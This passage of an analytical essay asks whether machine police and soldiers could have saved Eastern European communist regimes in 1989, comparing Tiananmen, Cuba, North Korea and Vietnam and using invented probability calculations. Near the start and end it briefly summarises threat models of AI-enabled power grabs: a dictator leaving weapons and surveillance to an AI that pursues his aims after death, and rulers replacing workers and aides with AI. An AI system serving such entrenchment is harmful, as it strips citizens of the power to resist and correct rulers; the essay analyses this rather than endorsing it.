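The crowds' beliefs also mattered. In *1989: how it ended* (2009), the journalist Neal Ascherson recalls that European communism was "braindead, but still had huge muscles". People in the streets thought they might be shot, he writes, but had lost respect for the men with guns, who "could kill, but they were no longer real". Automated enforcement would have given the regimes more force. The machines would have had no uniform or rank for people to stop respecting, and nobody would have expected them to believe in socialism.

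A regime that depends on one leader's conviction needs the same conviction in every successor. If each new leader has a 70 per cent chance of being willing to use the machines, the chance that three in a row are willing is about 34 per cent. An unwilling successor can switch them off, or use them to protect a free election. In the later profile, 80,000 Hours describes how a dictator could avoid this by leaving the state's weapons and surveillance to an advanced AI system that goes on pursuing his aims after his death. That would solve Caplan's succession problem, but it goes beyond the narrow case, which supposes machines that police but do not govern.

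## Why other communist regimes survived

Communist parties in China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba kept power when those in Eastern Europe lost it, and they did so with human soldiers and police. Any condition these countries shared with Eastern Europe cannot have been enough by itself to bring down a communist government. China is the most useful comparison because its leaders faced mass protest in 1989 and ordered the army to end it.

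### Beijing, 1989

Students began gathering in Tiananmen Square in April 1989 after the death of Hu Yaobang, a former party leader they saw as a reformer. By mid-May some were on hunger strike, and up to a million people had come out to support them. The party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, wanted to keep talking to the students.

On 17 May the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, met at the home of Deng Xiaoping. Deng was not a member, but he chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the army. According to the online 8964 Museum, he blamed one of Zhao's speeches for the continuing protests and decided to bring in troops. When the committee's five members met again that evening, two supported martial law, two opposed it and one abstained. Zhao accepted Deng's decision but refused to carry it out.

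In East Germany and Czechoslovakia, leaders who were ready to use force lost office within weeks. In China, Deng prevailed although many senior figures in the party and the army did not want violence. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) argues that he did so because the party needed one leader whose word was final, and because people who had devoted their lives to the party could not reject Deng without rejecting it too. Soldiers also respected him as a veteran of the revolution.

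Deng may have had a further motive for sending in the army. Su (2023) argues in *The Martial Law Decision* that it let him end the protest, remove Zhao and install a leadership that would continue his economic reforms. If so, Deng expected much more from a successful crackdown than Krenz or Urbánek did.

#### The general who refused

On 18 May Major General Xu Qinxian left the Beijing hospital where he was being treated for kidney stones and went to the regional military headquarters. He commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based about 150 kilometres south of the capital. His superiors told him to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles to Beijing by 20 May. Xu objected and said he did not want to take part.

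Historians knew the outline of this story from interviews. Xu told the historian Yang Jisheng, "I'd rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history" (Jacobs and Buckley, *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light*, 2014). In November 2025, six hours of film from his secret trial appeared online. Three historians of the protests told The New York Times that they considered the film genuine or saw no reason to doubt it (*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, 2025).

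The trial record, condensed in English in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), makes Xu's refusal look less absolute. Xu told the court that he had called the protests a mass political movement that needed a political solution. If the government had to use force, he thought the police would be enough, or the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He warned that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowd. But he also said that the 38th Army should carry out the martial law order, and that he was unwilling only as an individual. Under pressure from his superiors, he passed the order to his army's political commissar by secure telephone.

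The next day his fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all, and he began giving instructions for the move. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him. His refusal, the best known in the Chinese army, lasted about a day, and the army had already replaced him by the time he relented.

Xu had reasons to play down his defiance in court. Witnesses claimed he had said that such an order should come from the state, not the party, but he denied saying this. Torigian suspects that Xu mentioned the National People's Congress, China's legislature, but did not question the party's control of the army. The court reportedly sentenced him to five years in prison, and he died in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026).

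#### The first attempt fails

The 38th Army set out for Beijing without Xu on 20 May, and residents stopped it and the other units by filling the main junctions. The soldiers had orders not to fire. Chen Guang, then a 17-year-old soldier, told Jacobs and Buckley that students surrounded his convoy for three days. The students brought the men food, escorted them to toilets and argued with them on the way. When the convoy withdrew, some soldiers were in tears and had exchanged addresses with the students.

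The crowds did more to stop the army than Xu's refusal did. They succeeded, as the Leipzig marchers would on 9 October, but China's leaders, unlike East Germany's, tried again.

The leaders first tried to secure the soldiers' loyalty. For about ten days the troops stayed in camps outside the city, where they studied Deng's speeches and heard that a small group was trying to overthrow the party. Officers of the 38th had to attend meetings to condemn their former commander. Seven senior commanders, most or all of them retired, signed a petition against using the army. Deng's allies also disconnected many of the special telephones that senior officials used to talk to each other.

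The leaders also brought in far more troops. In *Foreword to 'The Martial Law Troops of June Fourth'* (2017), the historian Wu Renhua identifies units from 14 group armies, plus an airborne corps, the Beijing and Tianjin garrisons and the armed police. Eight of those group armies came from outside the Beijing military region. He puts the total at more than 200,000 troops, which is more than the whole East German army had. According to internal army documents, the leaders sent so many partly because Xu's refusal made them fear that the army would split.

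Deng used many formations, so the operation could survive some refusals. If it needed eight of 15 large formations, and each had an independent one in five chance of refusing, it would go ahead more than 99 times in 100. With a two in five chance of refusal, it would still go ahead nearly four times in five, compared with three times in five for a leader who relied on a single formation. Refusals are independent only if soldiers do not learn of refusals elsewhere, so a government has good reason to cut telephone lines.

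#### 3 and 4 June

On 3 June the troops received orders to reach the square by early the next day "at any cost". According to Wu, the leaders approved live fire between about 9:30 and 10 that night. The instruction was passed down by word of mouth and probably did not reach every unit. It did not make clear whether to shoot into the air or at people.

Wang Yongli, a soldier with the 38th, described civilians throwing bricks and bottles and attacking vehicles with iron bars. The soldiers shot into the air at first and then into the crowd. "No one said to shoot," he recalled. Most of the killing happened in the streets leading to the square.

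Nobody has established how many people died. The Chinese government put the toll at 200, including 23 soldiers and armed police. A doctor linked to the Chinese Red Cross told the American embassy on 4 June that around 2,600 people had died, according to China Brief's *The Tiananmen Massacre Remembered at 30 Years*.

Some units avoided the killing. Xu Feng, who commanded a division of the 39th Group Army, kept his men in the eastern suburbs and pretended his radio had broken. The 28th Group Army met protesters on its way in, did not open fire and missed its deadline, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *28th group army*. The operation continued without them. In Bucharest six months later, one general's order to withdraw was decisive because he commanded the whole army and the crowd was outside the building where Ceaușescu was.

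The documents that Jacobs and Buckley read show that Chinese army units did not fight one another, although soldiers were afraid that they might. A radar operator in the 39th Group Army took extra ammunition that night in case he had to fight the 38th. Accounts from the time suggested that the army had come closer to breaking apart than these documents show. The National Interest's *Tiananmen* describes gun battles between troops loyal to different commanders.

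The 38th also shows that a soldier's background does not reliably predict whether he will shoot. On 23 May the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the 38th was full of young men from the Beijing area, and quoted an American source who thought it the wrong army to use against the students. Yet under its new commander it became notorious for shooting protesters and bystanders. The soldiers may have wanted to prove their loyalty after Xu's disgrace.

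#### What machines would have changed in Beijing

Machines would probably have made the crackdown easier, but they were not necessary. Nobody could have argued with them for three days at a junction, and they would not have needed ten days of political lessons. But machines ordered not to fire would, like the soldiers, have had to stop in front of the crowds on 20 May, so the leaders would still have had to decide whether to kill people.

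Machines might also have killed fewer people. The armed police complained afterwards that they had lacked tear gas, shields and helmets, and some of the shooting came from frightened and angry men. A machine would not have fired out of fear or anger, though its designers would have had to define in advance what "at any cost" allowed.

Who controlled the machines could have mattered even more. Zhao was the first vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and on 24 May Yang said that some people in the army believed an order needed the signatures of Deng, Zhao and Yang himself. Human commanders could treat Deng's word as enough, but machines that required all three signatures would have stayed where they were.

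Colonel Wang Dong, who organised the petition, had argued that the party would be "committing suicide" if it killed ordinary people. Czechoslovakia's leaders made a similar prediction that November. Wang's prediction was wrong, and the Chinese party was still in power 37 years later. Xi Jinping, the present leader, attributes its survival to the army's obedience. He claimed in an internal speech that "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy" in 1989, but Xu's case contradicts this. In August 2026 he publicly praised the decision to suppress the protests, according to Outlook India's *Xi Jinping Praises Tiananmen Crackdown, Calls for ‘Indomitable Fighting Spirit’*.

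### Cuba after the Soviet Union

China had not depended on Moscow since the 1960s and had little foreign debt for its size. Cuba lost Soviet support, and had already stopped paying its Western creditors in 1986. The Soviet Union had bought most of Cuba's sugar at several times the world price and supplied almost all its oil. Common estimates put this support at several billion dollars a year, though the sum is as hard to establish as the Soviet subsidy to Eastern Europe.

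Soviet support for Cuba ended in 1991. Oil imports fell from about 13 million tonnes in 1989 to less than half that in 1993, and total imports fell by about three quarters. Output dropped by about 35 per cent in four years. The average person's daily food intake fell from around 2,900 calories to fewer than 1,900. Tens of thousands of people suffered eye or nerve damage, which doctors linked largely to poor diet. Cubans endured a deeper cut in living standards than the one East German planners had said would make their country ungovernable.

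Fidel Castro had led Cuba's 1959 revolution and had no wish to leave. In July 1989 his government shot General Arnaldo Ochoa, one of its most decorated commanders, after convicting him of drug trafficking and treason. Whatever the truth of the charges, other officers could see that a distinguished record would not protect them. The government also loosened its control of the economy. In 1993 it legalised the use of dollars and allowed people to work for themselves in many trades, and in 1994 it reopened private farmers' markets. The army shrank by at least half, and its officers went into business running hotels and shops. This gave them an income that depended on the government, so Castro did not have to rely on their political beliefs.

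In the largest protest, on 5 August 1994, thousands of people gathered on the Havana seafront and some broke windows and threw stones. Police and a brigade of construction workers armed with sticks dispersed them within hours. Castro then announced that his coastguard would no longer stop people from leaving, and more than 30,000 set out for Florida on rafts and small boats. The United States sent most of those it picked up to its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. In September it agreed to admit at least 20,000 Cubans a year legally, and Cuba agreed to stop the rafts.

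This exodus took away many of the people most likely to protest, whereas the East German one helped bring others onto the streets. The Cuban exodus was also much smaller, with about 0.3 per cent of Cubans leaving that summer, compared with 2 per cent of East Germans in 1989. The American government could decide how many Cubans to accept, but West Germany regarded every East German as a citizen.

### North Korea's famine

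North Korea stopped paying its Western debts in the 1970s and 1980s, and it too lost Soviet support. Moscow established relations with South Korea in September 1990 and from 1991 wanted hard currency for its exports to the North. Without cheap oil, factories closed and farms ran short of fertiliser. The South Korean central bank estimates that the North's output shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30 per cent in total.

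Kim Il Sung, who had ruled North Korea since the 1940s, died in July 1994, and his son Kim Jong Il took over. Floods in 1995 and 1996 turned existing hunger into famine, and the state could no longer supply the rations on which most townspeople depended. Estimates of the deaths vary widely, but many specialists put them between 600,000 and one million out of a population of about 22 million.

The younger Kim gave the army first claim on resources, although many soldiers went hungry too. The armed forces had more than a million members. That was around 5 per cent of the population, about twice the share that worked in East Germany's army and security services. The state sent political offenders to prison camps, often with their families. Officials tolerated illegal markets, where many people found the food that kept them alive. China kept sending oil and grain, and from 1995 other governments,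 including South Korea and the United States, gave food.

As far as anyone outside the country knows, no mass protest followed in North Korea, so the case shows little about whether soldiers would have fired on a crowd. It is better evidence that people were deterred from protesting. In the threshold model of protest, a penalty that reaches a person's children raises the number of protesters almost everyone would need to see before joining, and people who cannot travel or telephone freely have no way of learning that others are angry.

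### Vietnam's reforms

Vietnam also lost its Soviet aid, and it was poorer than North Korea. But its party had begun reforms in December 1986, when inflation was several hundred per cent a year. It gave farmland back to households to manage and freed most prices. In 1989 the country became one of the world's largest rice exporters, and its economy kept growing when the aid stopped.

Vietnam's Communist Party gave up much of its economic programme but kept its political control. In March 1990 it dismissed Trần Xuân Bách, a Politburo member who had called for more political pluralism. Laos followed a similar path. Leaders in both countries no longer believed in central planning, but they still wanted to rule. Arguments about ideological exhaustion tend to treat losing that belief and losing the will to rule as the same thing.

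### What these cases rule out

The table compares the survivors with three countries where the party lost power. Albania is a useful comparison because its communists, like China's, had won power largely through their own fighting and had broken with Moscow long before 1989.

| Country | Output at the time of crisis | Soviet support | How the rulers first won power | Did they keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
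| China | Still growing | None since the 1960s | Civil war | Yes |
| Vietnam | Still growing | Ended in 1991 | Wars against France and the South | Yes |
| Cuba | Fell by about 35 per cent | Ended in 1991 | Guerrilla war | Yes |
| North Korea | Fell by about 30 per cent | Ended in 1991 | Soviet occupation | Yes |
| Albania | Fell sharply from 1990 | None since 1961 | Partisan war | No |
| Romania | Stagnant | Little | Soviet occupation | No |
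| East Germany | Roughly stagnant | Withdrawn in 1989 | Soviet occupation | No |

A communist regime can survive bankruptcy and the loss of its patron if its leaders want to rule and its enforcers obey. Cuba and North Korea did, though they suffered both far more severely than any of the six European governments had by the autumn of 1989. They are the best historical evidence that automated enforcement could have mattered, because machines would have guaranteed the obedience that Cuba and North Korea had to secure with privileges, fear and political training.

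This evidence is limited because only China's government approved live fire against crowds as large as those in Eastern Europe. The leaders of all four surviving countries in the table also wanted to stay in power, so these cases cannot show what obedience achieves when leaders don't. Albania's party leader, Ramiz Alia, allowed opposition parties in December 1990 after a few days of student protest, even though he had a large and feared secret police. His party won an election the following spring and lost the next one in 1992.

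### Home-grown revolutions and imposed ones

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way would expect most of these outcomes. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), they argue that dictatorships born of violent social revolution are unusually durable, even in severe economic crises. Revolutionaries who try to transform a society provoke wars with enemies at home and abroad. Some of these governments lose and fall, but those that win emerge with a united leadership, a strong army and police loyal to the party, and few independent groups, such as churches or landowners, able to organise opposition.

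Communist rule in most of Eastern Europe began when the Soviet army arrived. The local parties did not have to win a war for power, and the officers who defended them had not built the state alongside their political leaders. Xu, by contrast, disagreed with the order but still thought his army should obey it, and he came back when colleagues reminded him of the bigger picture.

Albania and the Soviet Union had home-grown revolutions and their regimes still fell, which suggests that the stability a revolution gives a regime fades. In 1989 Deng, Castro and Kim Il Sung were revolutionaries still in command, while nobody in Gorbachev's Politburo had fought in 1917. Some regimes set up by the Soviets also lasted a long time. East Germany's lasted forty years under Soviet protection, and North Korea's survived without it. But the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 came soon after the Soviet occupation,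 and it may have strengthened Kim's government as revolutionary wars strengthened regimes elsewhere.

Machines would have provided only one part of what Levitsky and Way describe, the loyal force. They would not have made Krenz, Stoph and Honecker a united leadership or removed the Protestant churches in which the Leipzig marches began.

### What an East Germany with machines would still have lacked

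Nationalism helped the regimes that survived. Castro could blame the American embargo for Cuba's hardship, and China's and Vietnam's parties could present themselves as having driven out foreign armies. In Eastern Europe, national feeling mostly worked against governments that owed their power to Moscow. The economist Branko Milanović, quoted by Tausendfreund, sees the changes of 1989 as "revolutions of national emancipation" more than democratic ones. The problem was worst in East Germany, where many people felt they belonged to the same nation as the West Germans. But nationalism was not enough to save Ceaușescu, who had defied Moscow since 1968 and made national pride a large part of his propaganda.

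China also had economic growth, of about 10 per cent a year for most of the 1980s. Growth slowed to around 4 per cent in 1989 and 1990, but by 1992 it was faster than before. Most Chinese people still lived in villages, where incomes had risen since farming returned to households, and few of them had joined the protests. Tausendfreund describes the party's later method as delivering prosperity while banning public dissent. East Germany could not have copied this quickly. It was already industrial, so it had no large reserve of underemployed farmers to move into factories, and its factories struggled to sell to the West. Cuba and North Korea survived without growth, but only by imposing hardship, which would have been more difficult in East Germany, where people watched West German television.

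East Germany was in danger because it had both a rich neighbour with the same language and an open route to it. The neighbour alone is often given as the reason the regime could not last, but Cuba and North Korea faced a similar pull. Cuba is about 150 kilometres from Florida, which has a large community of Cuban exiles. North Korea borders South Korea, which treats people from the other half of the nation as its own citizens, as West Germany did. Fewer than a thousand North Koreans had reached the South by 1998. The land border between them was heavily mined and guarded, and China sent back many of those who escaped across its border.

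Automated enforcement could have closed East Germany's own borders, but it could not have made the neighbours cooperate. Until September 1989 Hungary had a treaty obligation to stop East Germans from travelling on to the West, much as China did for North Korea. Once Hungary let them through, East Germany could keep its people in only by stopping them from going to Hungary. Unlike Castro and the Kims, its leaders would also have faced a former protector, the Soviet Union, that still had an army in the country and wanted them to reform.

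## What machines could have changed, country by country

In the narrow case, all six Eastern European governments would have had enforcers at least as obedient as those in Cuba and North Korea. How much this would have helped each one depends on what else it had already lost.

The table gives a judgement for each country, inferred from evidence on its army, leaders, debts and allies. It assumes the machines were working by the time the leaders had to decide what to do. For Poland and Hungary, that means early 1989, because both governments had given away too much by the autumn.

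| Country | What failed first | Would machine police and soldiers have repaired it? | What would probably have failed next | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | The leaders' will to rule without Solidarity | No | Soviet backing | Fairly high |
| Hungary | The leaders' will to rule alone | No | Western credit | High |
| East Germany | Soviet backing | Partly: they could replace Soviet troops but not Soviet consent | Money | Low |
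| Czechoslovakia | The order to use force | Perhaps, until about 23 November | Soviet backing | Moderate |
| Bulgaria | The elite's support for Zhivkov | Only if he alone controlled them | Money | Moderate |
| Romania | Deterrence in Timișoara, then obedience in Bucharest | Yes, if they took orders from Ceaușescu alone | The economy, because of strikes | Fairly high for the winter, low after that |

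### Romania and Bulgaria

Romania is the clearest case where machines could have helped the regime, because Ceaușescu gave the order to fire and never withdrew it. He owed Western banks almost nothing, and Moscow had no troops in his country, so neither could easily have stopped him. Hall (2000), in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*, points out that the violence in Romania came from the regime, not the demonstrators, so machines would have faced unarmed crowds.

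Robot soldiers would not have restarted Romania's economy. Workers in Timișoara had already walked out, and the machines could have occupied their factories but not run them. If the strike had spread to power stations and railways, the country would have stopped working even with Ceaușescu in control of the streets.

Ziblatt (1998) groups Romania with Bulgaria as countries where other members of the party elite replaced the communist leaders in an internal coup. He would probably reject the emphasis on soldiers' obedience in Bucharest, because on his account Ceaușescu fell when generals and officials deserted him. If so, machines would have saved Ceaușescu only if no general could give them orders.

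Zhivkov's colleagues did not need mass protests to remove him, so he too would have had to control the machines personally. If he had kept power, he would have faced the debt crisis of March 1990 and the food rationing that followed. Human enforcers had kept Ceaușescu in power through food shortages, so machines might have done the same for Zhivkov for one winter.

### East Germany and Czechoslovakia

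Historians disagree most about East Germany because they disagree about which of the regime's supports failed first. Kramer thinks it was Moscow's support for repression. *The Various Endgames*, a chapter of the history *Return to Diversity*, similarly concludes that Gorbachev "tolled doom" for most of the region's communist regimes when he stopped offering the Soviet army as backup. On this view, machines could not have saved Honecker without Moscow's consent.

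In his Princeton University interview, Kotkin dates the failure to before Moscow withdrew its support, and machines are useless to leaders who have already given up. But in the passage of *Uncivil Society* reprinted by Far Outliers, he adds that where the establishment was determined to hold on, it took "a shove" from mass protest to bring it down. Honecker was determined to hold on, so even on Kotkin's account, machines that kept the crowds small might have delayed his fall.

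The political scientist Adam Roberts gives the crowds more credit, arguing in *Civil Resistance in the East European and Soviet Revolutions* (1991) that civil resistance, and for the most part not military force, ended communist rule. He would presumably say that deterrence failed first in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. This view is the most favourable to machines because it makes the crowd the main threat. Garton Ash, in The New York Review of Books, also rejects Kotkin's claim that attention to the opposition outside Poland belongs to "the realm of fiction". But he thinks a Soviet decision to back repression could have saved East Germany, so he would probably agree that Soviet backing belongs in that row.

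Kramer suggests that the East German party might also have survived if Krenz had replaced Honecker in June or July, because Krenz might then have reached compromises with church leaders and stopped the unrest before it spread. Machines would have made this less likely. Honecker would have had less reason to compromise, and he would have been harder for his colleagues to remove if he controlled the machines himself.

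*The End of Communist Rule in East-Central Europe*, a four-country comparison from 1991, traces the collapse in Poland and Hungary to failed reform, and in Czechoslovakia and East Germany to a refusal to reform. That refusal left the latter two governments exposed to a sudden and total breakdown. Automated enforcement would have made it easier for them to keep refusing, and might have made the eventual breakdown worse.

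In *Gorbachev's go-ahead*, an interview by András Schweitzer, Kramer says the beatings in Prague on 17 November backfired because the police used so little force, whereas China's large-scale killing worked. If he is right, machines would have helped only a leader who was ready to kill many people, and Jakeš had about a week to decide whether to do so. Kramer would also rank Soviet backing first among the factors in Czechoslovakia, though Adamec had several other reasons to oppose force.

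### Poland and Hungary

Kramer would also reject the table's row on Poland. He told Schweitzer that Jaruzelski would have used force in 1989 if Moscow had approved, and that the interior ministry had planned for martial law after the June elections. Gorbachev accepted the election result, so the ministry shelved the plan.

This is hard to reconcile with the previous winter, when Jaruzelski threatened to resign unless his party legalised Solidarity. He may have wanted Solidarity as a junior partner while still hoping to keep it out of government. Either way, machines would have added little, because his police had obeyed in 1981 and again in May 1988, and machines could not have given him Moscow's approval.

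Poland also had few crowds to disperse. Kotkin finds it paradoxical that the enormous demonstrations of 1989 took place in countries without a strong organised opposition like Poland's. The Polish government faced strikes and then an election. Robot police could have cleared strikers out of the mines, but the government would still have needed miners to dig the coal.

According to Kotkin, the Polish and Hungarian parties hoped to use the opposition to push through painful economic measures and then discovered that they had capitulated. Kramer thinks Moscow could still have reversed the changes in Hungary until September or October, probably without violence. It could have backed Grósz against the reformers, ordered him to end the talks with the opposition, and later replaced him with someone stricter. But Kramer found no sign that any senior Hungarian communist had planned for such a reversal,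 so there would have been nobody to order machines to enforce it.

The six countries also affected one another. Kramer notes that the Soviet leadership decided on 30 October 1956 to withdraw its troops from Hungary and let the revolution proceed, then reversed itself the next day, partly because unrest was spreading to neighbouring countries. He thinks a communist collapse in Hungary would have spread then, as communist collapse did in 1989. If Jaruzelski had imposed martial law again in June 1989, East Germans would have had much less reason to believe that Moscow would tolerate change. Machines in Warsaw might therefore have helped Honecker more than machines in Leipzig, provided that Moscow had let Jaruzelski use them.

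### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose a government survives only if its leaders order force, the enforcers carry out the order, and the state can withstand the aftermath. If the chances of these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.06.

If machines are certain to carry out the order, the government's chance of survival doubles to 0.12. Leaders who no longer fear refusal might also be more willing to give the order, as in the model of a leader's decision. If the chance that they give it rises to 0.5, the chance of survival becomes 0.5 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.20. The government is then more than three times as likely to survive as it was without machines, but it still falls four times out of five.

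| Change to the calculation with machines | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Chance of an order is 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Chance of an order is 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Chance of living with the aftermath is 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of living with the aftermath is 0.9 | 0.45 |

Once obedience is certain, a government's survival depends most on whether the state can live with the aftermath, and almost as much on whether the leaders are willing to give the order. However determined the leaders are, the government's chance of survival cannot exceed the chance that the state can live with the aftermath. Machines could even leave a government no better off. If a massacre by machines caused such a severe boycott or such anger that the chance of living with the aftermath fell from 0.4 to 0.12, the chance of survival would be 0.06, the same as without machines.

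The estimate for each country depends on the chance that its leaders would order force. Ceaușescu did give the order, so that chance is 1 for Romania, and machines certain to obey raise his chance of survival from 0.20 to 0.40. If the chance was 0.05 for Hungary's leaders, the same machines raise their chance of survival only from 0.01 to 0.02.

The calculation treats the three chances as independent, and they probably were not. Adamec and Urbánek opposed force because they expected a bad aftermath. Convincing them that the state could manage the aftermath would also have made an order to use force more likely, which is another reason the aftermath matters so much.

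### An earlier start and a longer test

The chance of living with the aftermath means little without a stated time period. In the next table, the invented chance falls as the period gets longer, while the other numbers stay the same.

| The government has to last until | Chance of living with the aftermath | Survival with human enforcers | Survival with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1990 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
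| The end of 1991 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| The end of 1999 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.05 |

Machines improve the odds of survival by the same proportion over each period, but a 40 per cent chance of lasting the winter is a serious prospect, unlike a 5 per cent chance of lasting the decade. Urbánek guessed that force would gain two or three months, which fits the top row of the table. Poland's martial law kept the party in power for more than seven years, though Moscow then wanted the crackdown to succeed. In January 1989 Honecker declared that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained, a far longer period than any in the table.

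How quickly the chances should fall is disputed. Macmillan's *The Collapse of Communism in the East Bloc*, a textbook chapter, says that long-standing economic weaknesses had "in some ways, made revolt inevitable", which suggests that machines could only have postponed it. Kramer argues that nothing about 1989 was inevitable, and says he knew nobody in the mid-1980s who predicted it. *Le grand dessein international de Gorbatchev et l’effondrement du communisme en Europe*, an essay on Gorbachev's foreign policy, takes a middle position. It describes the Soviet economy in 1985 as in bad shape but not close to breakdown, and argues that different policies could have produced a different or slower collapse.

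A successful crackdown might also have changed the Soviet Union's future. Kramer writes that losing Eastern Europe damaged Gorbachev politically and cast doubt on the Soviet Union's own survival. If machines had held the bloc together through 1990, the Soviet Union might have lasted beyond 1991 and kept sending its allies oil. But the crackdown might instead have weakened the Soviet Union, because Gorbachev's opponents in Moscow might have used the bloodshed to remove him, or a boycott might have hurt the Soviet economy too.

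The outcome also depends on when the machines arrive. Machines that appeared in October 1989 would have come too late for the communist parties of Poland and Hungary. In Poland, the non-communist Tadeusz Mazowiecki was already prime minister, although communist generals still ran the army and the police. The machines would have arrived just in time for the other four governments.

Machines introduced in 1980 would have made less difference in Poland, where human enforcers crushed Solidarity a year later anyway, than in Bulgaria, where Zhivkov was then strong enough to claim personal control of them. East Germany would have spent less on soldiers and police for nine years, and its citizens would have learned what the machines could do before any crowd formed. Romania's regime would probably have gained too, because people who had watched machines put down the Brașov revolt in 1987 might not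 have come out to protest in Timișoara.

### If machines also did the work

In the wide case, machines also replace most workers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest in their Forethought study that strikes and civil disobedience might fail, because a new ruler could replace the people who refused to work. The Polish strikers would then have lost their main leverage. In 1988 the government needed Wałęsa because he could persuade miners and dockers to return to work, and it would not have needed him if machines had been doing their jobs.

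A regime might have gained this advantage by automating only a few key industries. Poland had roughly 17 million workers, of whom about 400,000 mined coal, the country's main source of hard currency. Replacing the miners, dockers, railway workers and power-station staff with machines would have removed most of the power of a general strike while leaving the great majority of people in their jobs.

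Cost would have been a difficulty. Forethought cites an estimate that humanoid robots now cost about 18 dollars an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. In 1988 the average Polish wage was about 120 dollars a month at the official exchange rate, or some 70 cents an hour. Even at a dollar an hour, a robot working at a human pace would have cost more than a miner. A government might still have paid the difference to avoid strikes, but it would have needed hard currency if it bought the robots abroad.

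The Polish record of the 1980s would no longer be a good guide if machines had done the work themselves, because they might have done it well, which police could not make people do. The government would also have had less need to seek consent for price rises.

Forethought compares the effect of automation on politics to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals tend to become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing their citizens. A state that lived on the output of machines could neglect its people in the same way. The exodus from East Germany would also have mattered less. In 1989 almost every adult who left was a lost worker, but a government that did not need workers could have let its opponents go, as Castro did in 1994 when he allowed Cubans to leave on rafts.

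Later writers disagree about how far this would free a ruler from his people. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, suggests that control of automated infrastructure may come to matter more than taxes on a large workforce, and that robot soldiers may accept orders that human soldiers would refuse. One reader objected that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the government was prepared to kill or expel nearly everyone. A government without legitimacy would face sabotage even if nobody could strike. Another reader concluded that the argument depends on whether the ruler is willing to kill or expel people on that scale.

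That willingness was rare in 1989. If machine workers raised the chance of living with the aftermath from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of survival in the invented calculation would double to 0.40, still below a half because the leaders would order force only half the time. Wide automation might also change how often they ordered it. Forethought warns that a ruler could eventually replace even his closest supporters with AI systems. If Zhivkov had been able to do without his foreign, defence and prime ministers, far fewer people could have removed him. But he would have had to dismiss them before they acted, and by 1988 he was probably too weak to do so.
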